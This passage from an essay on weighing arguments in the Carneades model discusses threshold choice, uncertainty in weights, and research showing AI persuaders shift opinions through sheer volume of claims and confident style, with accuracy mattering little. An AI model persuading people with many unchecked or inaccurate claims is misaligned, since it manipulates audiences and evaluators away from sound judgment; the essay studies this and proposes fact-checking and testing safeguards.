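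The objection confuses thresholds that people choose with thresholds that they discover. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is exact because people chose it, and nobody takes it as a discovery that driving at 51 is dangerous. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) makes a similar point about legal standards, which it describes as a matter of policy that probability theory doesn't settle. An evaluator who just answers "yes, that's enough" must also draw the line somewhere. Writing the threshold down lets other people see it and argue for a different one.

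A weight is more like the speed of the car, but we have no instrument to measure it, so the objection is stronger here. The best an evaluator can do is give a range and check whether her grade changes within it. Suppose Amina thinks each of her weights could be wrong by 0.04 in either direction. The case for a ban then leads by at least 0.32 and the argument against it weighs at least 0.31, so her grade is clear and convincing evidence throughout the range. Bruno's weights are so close together that the same uncertainty could reverse their order, so he should report "a scintilla or preponderance".

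If Amina's weights could each be wrong by 0.1, her range is much less useful. With weights of 0.65 and 0.45, the case for a ban meets only preponderance, and with 0.85 and 0.25 it is beyond reasonable doubt. She can be certain only that the case for a ban outweighs the case against it. That is still worth knowing, and reporting it is more honest than giving a single grade, but she may not be able to judge the weights precisely enough to use four grades.

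AI evaluators make the problem worse because they can easily produce numbers to two decimal places. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, which is a particular problem when they should find that a claim is unproven. A developer could test how stable a model's answers are by asking it to weigh the same arguments several times, in a different order each time, and reporting the range of weights. This wouldn't show whether the weights are right, because a model can give the same bad answer every time.

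### Persuasion without support

A language model that writes well could get an audience to give its arguments more weight without offering better reasons. In the experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters, four of them world champions, could choose the issues and had prepared for about eight hours.

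The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a system to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

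People also rated the restricted system's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale. These ratings are the closest measure in the experiments to the weights in Carneades. If longer messages raised an evaluator's weight for a ban from 0.55 to 0.65, with 0.30 against, her grade would rise from preponderance to clear and convincing evidence. Carneades couldn't detect the error, because an argument's strength in the model is whatever the audience judges it to be.

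Style may have a similar effect on moral judgments. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* uses this to explain an earlier finding that people preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning to that of students. Christian Terwiesch, who helped compare GPT-4 with Appiah, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

AI evaluators are vulnerable too. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to write moral arguments by rewarding it for the ones it judged best. Of the features of language they measured, the reward most strongly favoured words like "must" and "should", and the model began using them much more. After training, it was less likely to change its verdict on a difficult dilemma when the options were reordered (6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3). But it was slightly worse at identifying the morals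 of fables (53.4 per cent correct, down from 56.5), so writing arguments that it rated highly evidently did not go with better moral judgment. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which tested how simulated jurors respond to emotional statements by defendants, found that the jurors' first impressions were hard to change and that ideology and affinity affected their decisions.

The best reply is to have someone check a persuasive text's factual claims before evaluators assign weights. In Carneades, an argument with a false premise is not applicable, whatever weight the audience gives it. The check has to come from outside the conversation, because participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were inaccurate.

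A second person can then reduce the text to its premises, exceptions and conclusion, and merge any reasons that repeat each other. The evaluator weighs this summary without seeing the original. She should also see the best arguments for the other side, at about the same length. These steps are quite practical for an organisation that evaluates written arguments, but none of them is possible in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

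Experiments can also measure how much the writing matters. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, take 15 appeal cases on which real judges disagreed, have stronger and weaker models argue each side, and measure how far an AI judge's decision depends on which models argued. They point out that a judge who never changes her mind is as bad as one who always agrees with the better advocate. An organisation could test its evaluators the same way, with several versions of the octopus argument that share the same premises. If an evaluator's weight rises from 0.55 to 0.65 when a more fluent writer presents the same reasons, the extra 0.1 comes from the writing.

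The lower weight isn't necessarily the right one. A vivid description of an octopus in a bare tank might manipulate a reader, or it might help her understand for the first time what "suffering" in the premise means. She could wait a few weeks and weigh the argument again. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so a weight that falls over time may not have been too high at first.
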